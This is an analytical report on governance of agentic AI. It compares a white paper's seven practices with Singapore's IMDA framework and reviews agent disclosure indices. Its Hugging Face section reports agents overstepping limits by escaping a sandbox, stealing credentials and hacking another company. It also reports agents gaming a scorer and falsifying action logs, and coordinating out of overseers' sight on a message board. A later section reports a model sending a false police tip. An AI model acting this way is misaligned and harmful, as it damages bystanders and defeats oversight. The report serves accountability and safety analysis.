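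The May 2026 version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* has a counterpart to each of the seven practices. It lists two later OpenAI guides among its resources but doesn't cite the white paper, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the white paper influenced it.

| Practice in the white paper | Singapore's advice | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating suitability | Test the whole workflow repeatedly in realistic conditions, then introduce the agent gradually | Adds tests of several agents working together |
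| Constraining actions and requiring approval | Give the agent only the tools it needs, and require approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Adds checks on the people who give approval |
| Default behaviours | Have the agent summarise the request and ask for clarification before it starts | Prefers fixed limits to instructions that an agent might ignore |
| Legibility | Log the agent's plan and reasoning for the user to check | Very similar, including the warning that written reasoning may be misleading |
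| Automatic monitoring | Use alerts, statistical checks and other agents to find unusual behaviour | Adds a planned response to each type of alert |
| Attributability | Give each agent a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent | Concentrates on tracking agents within an organisation, not on helping outsiders trace them |
| Interruptibility | Prepare ways to take agents offline, and consider fallbacks | Gives much less detail |

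IMDA's advice on human approval is more practical than the white paper's. It advises organisations to measure how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. Very fast decisions or very few rejections may mean that people have stopped checking, but they may also mean that the requests are harmless. Planting a dangerous request, as Anthropic did with its testers, gives clearer evidence.

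IMDA also wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear. One of its examples is a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Before running a complicated command, the agent explains in plain language what the command will do, for instance that it will back up a database without changing the original. This partly answers the white paper's question about how to give users enough context.

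IMDA lists factors that make an agent riskier. Harm is likely to be worse if the agent can change sensitive data or do things that are hard to reverse. Mistakes are more likely if the task is complex, if the agent chooses its own steps or if it reads material from outside the organisation. Like the white paper, IMDA gives no numerical scale for deciding how many precautions an agent needs.

Dayos, an automation company, used similar factors to divide its own staff's IT support requests. An agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer must approve it. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports that it saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study is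 good evidence that a company can apply the factors, but it gives no error rate, so it is weak evidence that they make agents safer.

The framework also covers attackers, which the white paper left out. IMDA advises organisations to work out how someone might attack an agent and to trace where untrusted information can travel through the system. Google ran tests with Singaporean agencies in which agents that operate a web browser had to talk to chatbots. A malicious chatbot could try to give the agents harmful instructions, and in some cases they visited arbitrary web addresses when told to.

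The two documents divide responsibility somewhat differently. IMDA holds the organisation that deploys an agent accountable, along with the people who oversee it. It also splits the white paper's deployer role into several, including suppliers of platforms, tools and finished applications. If several companies are involved, IMDA advises them to set out their obligations in contracts. This is progress, because the white paper did not cover how to divide duties within one role. But a small company may have little power to negotiate with a large AI supplier, and a contract between two companies doesn't settle whom an injured outsider should sue.

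IMDA wrote the framework for organisations that deploy agents, so the framework contains little about how developers should train models. IMDA does ask employers to make sure that staff keep the basic skills of jobs that agents take over, so that they can do the work themselves if the agents fail. This would help the loan company whose chatbots all broke down on the same day, although it would still have far too few employees to handle 10,000 applications.

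The white paper covers shutdown more thoroughly than IMDA, which recommends termination and fallback plans for catastrophic failures but doesn't work through what should happen to a half-finished task. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), requires the company's own models to accept shutdown.

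Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework is close to the baseline that Shavit and colleagues wanted, because it sets out good practice for companies in advance. But IMDA doesn't promise that companies that follow it will escape liability, so the legal benefit of following it remains uncertain.

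## The practices in deployed agents and in the Hugging Face incident

### OpenAI's own agents

After Shavit's talk in April 2024, an audience member suggested that people could set spending limits for their agents, as they do for cash withdrawals. Shavit liked the idea. He didn't think any OpenAI system could yet start a transaction without a review, though he invited his colleagues to correct him. He also thought payments were easier to protect than most other actions, because banks already check them.

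OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, could use websites on a person's behalf. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records that the agent needed the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. That rule would have given the white paper's cheesecake shopper a chance to refuse the plane ticket to Japan. But users typed harmless questions and requests to act on websites into the same chat window, so they might not expect a request to have real consequences.

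In December 2026 Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI also offered personal agents called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. Such an agent may ask for confirmation before buying something, but that check covers only a small part of what it can do. Shavit pointed out in his talk that even an agent without a purchasing tool could email someone and ask them to act for it.

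### What other companies disclose

Staufer and colleagues set out to compare the most widely used agents and chose 30 from 95 candidates. Each agent had to do most of a task independently, pursue broad goals, change things outside the conversation and cope with vague instructions. It also had to be popular or come from a large or prominent developer, and the public had to be able to use it for general tasks without programming skills. The final list had 12 chat assistants, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms where businesses build their own agents.

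The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public documents, with a cutoff at the end of 2025. They didn't test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

| What the index found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
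| Detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| Stable technical identifiers that websites can check | 7 |

A company may test its agent carefully and publish nothing, so these figures measure disclosure better than safety. The lack of published results still matters for the white paper's baseline, because a customer who can't see test results has to repeat the tests or trust the seller.

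The companies that did describe their controls had made very different choices. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, didn't use the approval steps that ChatGPT agent did. HubSpot, which sells business software, required approval by default in the agents its customers built, but agents that started automatically could run without it. Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot can't foresee every use of its platform and its customers can't inspect the underlying model. The white paper raised this problem of two firms sharing the deployer's role but didn't solve it.

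ChatGPT agent was the only one of the 30 that signed its web requests cryptographically, much as Shavit had imagined. The signature proved that a request came from ChatGPT agent but did not identify the user to the website. Six other agents presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself.

*Putting agentic AI systems to work* (September 2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), draws on interviews at 25 organisations in 11 countries. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. Many let an agent work alone up to a set point, then required a person to review or approve the next step. They mostly used agents where people could check the results and where mistakes were limited or reversible.

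OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) covers 31 organisations that reported under a G7 code of conduct. Of these, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of the 26 described specific ways of identifying risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the agent's tools, memory and connections. One of the eight was a micro-enterprise, so such an assessment doesn't require a large compliance department.

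These accounts come from the organisations themselves. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* explains that reporting under the code is voluntary, and careful companies are probably more willing to take part. An interviewee also has little reason to admit that nobody is watching the agents.

Good disclosure doesn't guarantee that a company applies its safeguards everywhere. An index by Staufer and colleagues listed OpenAI among the companies with the most extensive safety reporting, but five months after it was published, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

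### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The isolation failed, and the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face.

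There had been warnings for weeks. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal service in May, although OpenAI had not intended them to communicate. Late that month, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.

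On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the internal service. OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access, took the service offline and fixed the weakness it had identified. But the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had internet access and a new message board.

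The main attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. In a summary with the same title as METR's investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted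 for roughly 5%.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not investigate its agents until 19 July, when another security alert led it to do so. The agents had meanwhile gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 20 July, after Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, the two companies compared evidence and linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents.

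OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face what it had found and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. By 23 July staff had reported that everything using that family of research models was shut down, but they found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The test's designers had unintentionally made some tasks impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the board during the attack.

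Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They then anticipated that an automatic scorer might read their records and reject flags obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check the records for cheating, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

### How the practices held up

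OpenAI had deliberately relaxed some of the practices for the test. Its products give agents standing instructions to stay within bounds, use filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and can have a second model review risky actions. None of these safeguards applied to the test. OpenAI had a good reason to remove the filters, because blocking hacking requests would have made a test of hacking pointless.

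The lack of automatic monitoring is much harder to justify. OpenAI was already using monitors that read its models' reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding work, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. A monitor that only alerts staff wouldn't have prevented the evaluations from measuring what the agents could do. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concluded that the company's monitoring was inadequate.

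OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible because the agents were open in their reasoning. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. However, OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, an advantage no monitor would have had in July. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the safeguards worked.

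An earlier alert might also have changed nothing. On 27 June a tool raised the alarm and people investigated, but the run continued. At the time, someone had to decide to stop a run. OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the problem more directly than a better monitor would. OpenAI is also working on ways to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

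The agents' default behaviour was poor. They rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and OpenAI found that a complex kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and then either stopping or asking for clarification, the second of which the white paper recommends.

The deployer's instructions also seem to matter a great deal. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This is the strongest evidence in the incident for the white paper's advice on defaults, though OpenAI ran the experiments itself and calls them preliminary in its technical report.

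Approval failed in a way the white paper had not described. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused to wait for permission, as a careful agent should. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

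METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90% quickly joined in. A few agents refused on ethical grounds. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, so a test of one agent in isolation could easily have missed the group's influence. Shavit acknowledged in 2024 that the white paper did not cover in depth how agents affect one another.

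The incident also complicates the advice on legibility, because a deployer can't treat a log as independent evidence if the agent can change it. The agents' written reasoning, which Shavit and colleagues had warned might be unreliable, was often candid. But in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had made the record of its actions show a false result for a command. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents were mainly trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

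Unique identifiers probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face much. The agents got in with stolen credentials, and an agent that does this is unlikely to present its own identifier. The companies linked the agents to the break-in by comparing the stolen credentials and server records, much as investigators would with a human intruder.

### Who was responsible

OpenAI trained the models, ran the system and set the tasks, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. The white paper's division of responsibility among those three parties therefore did little to locate the fault. But the overlap makes OpenAI the obvious answer to the white paper's basic question of who is accountable for the harm. Hugging Face was a bystander that had never agreed to take part in the test.

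Shavit had feared confusion between companies, but here it arose between teams inside one company. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, points out that researchers could see strange model behaviour, security staff could see suspicious network activity, and engineers could see a broken service. Each group had part of the evidence, and the people who decided to restart the tests did not have all of it.

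Singh compares this with the Challenger space shuttle disaster of 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that engineers had come to accept technical problems after repeatedly judging the risk manageable. Singh recommends that OpenAI's safety team review the findings of both research and security staff before work restarts, and that it have the power to refuse a restart. Singh also recommends that the company record its reasons so that others can examine them. These recommendations add to the white paper, which says much less about who may restart an agent than about who may stop it.

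More broadly, Singh objects to the phrase "going rogue", arguing that it treats the agents' autonomy as the cause of the breach and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made it possible. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices. Khlaaf also says that talk of autonomy excuses OpenAI while making its models look powerful.

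Others think the phrase is accurate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the incident an early example of an AI system going rogue, because the agents entered another company's network without any human knowing or approving. It adds that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that AI companies are responsible for their models and don't fully control them. This seems right and fits the white paper's reasoning. A company that can't predict what its agents will do has more reason to watch them closely and stop them early. Khlaaf's point about engineering still holds, because OpenAI could have stopped the run on 27 June without understanding why the agents behaved as they did.

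OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. It writes that the incident should never have happened and that weaknesses in its response contributed. It calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world and expects other companies' models to reach similar abilities soon. It paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It now requires that the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored whenever they use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

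OpenAI has also backed a provision in the FRONTIER Act, a proposed US bill, that would require independent verification, and has promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. METR's investigation shows why the terms of such access matter. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment other than free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledged that it took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators when it drafted the report, but it stands by its conclusions. Singh wants evaluators to be able to examine the company's decisions as well as the agents' behaviour.

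### A false tip to the police

Anthropic had a much smaller incident in the same month. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

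The harm was slight, but monitoring did worse than in OpenAI's case. The attack on Hugging Face was large enough for the victim to notice, and it left evidence that two companies could compare. The police had little reason to investigate a single message on a public form, which looks like any other crank tip, so discovery depended almost entirely on Anthropic reading its own records.

An identifier would also have been more useful here than at Hugging Face. If the form had required automated visitors to give one, and the model had done so, the police could have traced the tip to Anthropic the same day. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic described other unintended actions on real websites and judged their impact minimal. It still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.
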